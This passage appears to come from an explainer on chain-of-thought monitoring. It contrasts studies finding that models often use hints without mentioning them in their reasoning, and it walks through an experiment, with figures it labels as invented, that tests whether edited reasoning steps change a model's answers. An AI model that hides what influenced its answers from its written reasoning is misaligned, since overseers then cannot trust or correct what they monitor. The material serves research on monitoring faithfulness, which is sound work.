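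The evidence on hints seems to conflict. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* tested 11 models from six families and found that they often used simple hints without saying so. When using a hint required computation, the models gave the hinted answer hardly more often than they would have without it. But Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions, with relative drops of 44% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 32% for DeepSeek R1.

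One study varies how hard the question is, and the other varies how much work it takes to use the hint. A hint that gives the answer's letter is just as easy to use on a hard science question as on an easy one, and a harder question gives the model more reason to use it. The work needed to use a hint seems to force the model to include it in the text. An overseer should therefore ask whether the model could do the undesired part of the task without writing, rather than whether the whole task is hard, and should ask again for each new model because the answer can change.

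### A worked report on 200 invented problems

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher tests one model on 200 word problems like the one about Mark's buttons. In each chain, the step under test gives the last total before the final operation. The researcher cuts everything after that step, so no answer line remains, and then leaves the step intact, rewords it, deletes it or changes its total. Each false total implies a different final answer. The model continues for up to 300 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Every reply contains a readable answer.

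| Measure | Count out of 200 | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with full reasoning | 184 | 92% (87–95%) |
| Correct with no reasoning | 58 | 29% (23–36%) |
| Answer changed, step intact | 0 | 0% (0–2%) |
| Answer changed, step reworded | 6 | 3% (1–6%) |
| Answer changed, step deleted (deletion effect) | 34 | 17% (12–23%) |
| Answer changed, step corrupted (corruption effect) | 112 | 56% (49–63%) |
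| Follow-through: gave the answer the false total implies | 104 | 52% (45–59%) |
| Repair: gave the original answer despite the false total | 88 | 44% (37–51%) |

The other eight corrupted runs ended in a third answer. The intact step never changed an answer, so the share of answers that changed after each edit is the size of that edit's effect. After deletion, the model gave the answer implied by the false total only twice, so coincidence can't explain how often it gave that answer after corruption. In 149 of the 166 runs where the answer survived deletion, the model wrote the missing total again before answering. Of the 88 repairs, 61 included a written correction.

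Both edits used the same problems, so the report also gives the counts for each pair of results.

| | Answer kept after corruption | Answer changed after corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Answer kept after deletion | 80 | 86 |
| Answer changed after deletion | 8 | 26 |

The corruption effect is 39 percentage points larger than the deletion effect, with a 95% interval of 31 to 47 points calculated from the paired counts. McNemar's test, which Young uses to compare classifiers on the same cases, uses only the 94 problems where the two edits gave different results. Those problems split 86 to 8, which would almost never happen by chance if the edits were equally likely to change an answer.

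The report's conclusion reads:

On these problems, a false total changed 56% of the model's answers, nearly always to the answer that total implied. Deleting the total changed 17%, because the model usually wrote it again. These results show that the model often uses a written total when one is present, but not that its reasoning includes everything that influenced its answers or that the same rates would hold on harder problems.
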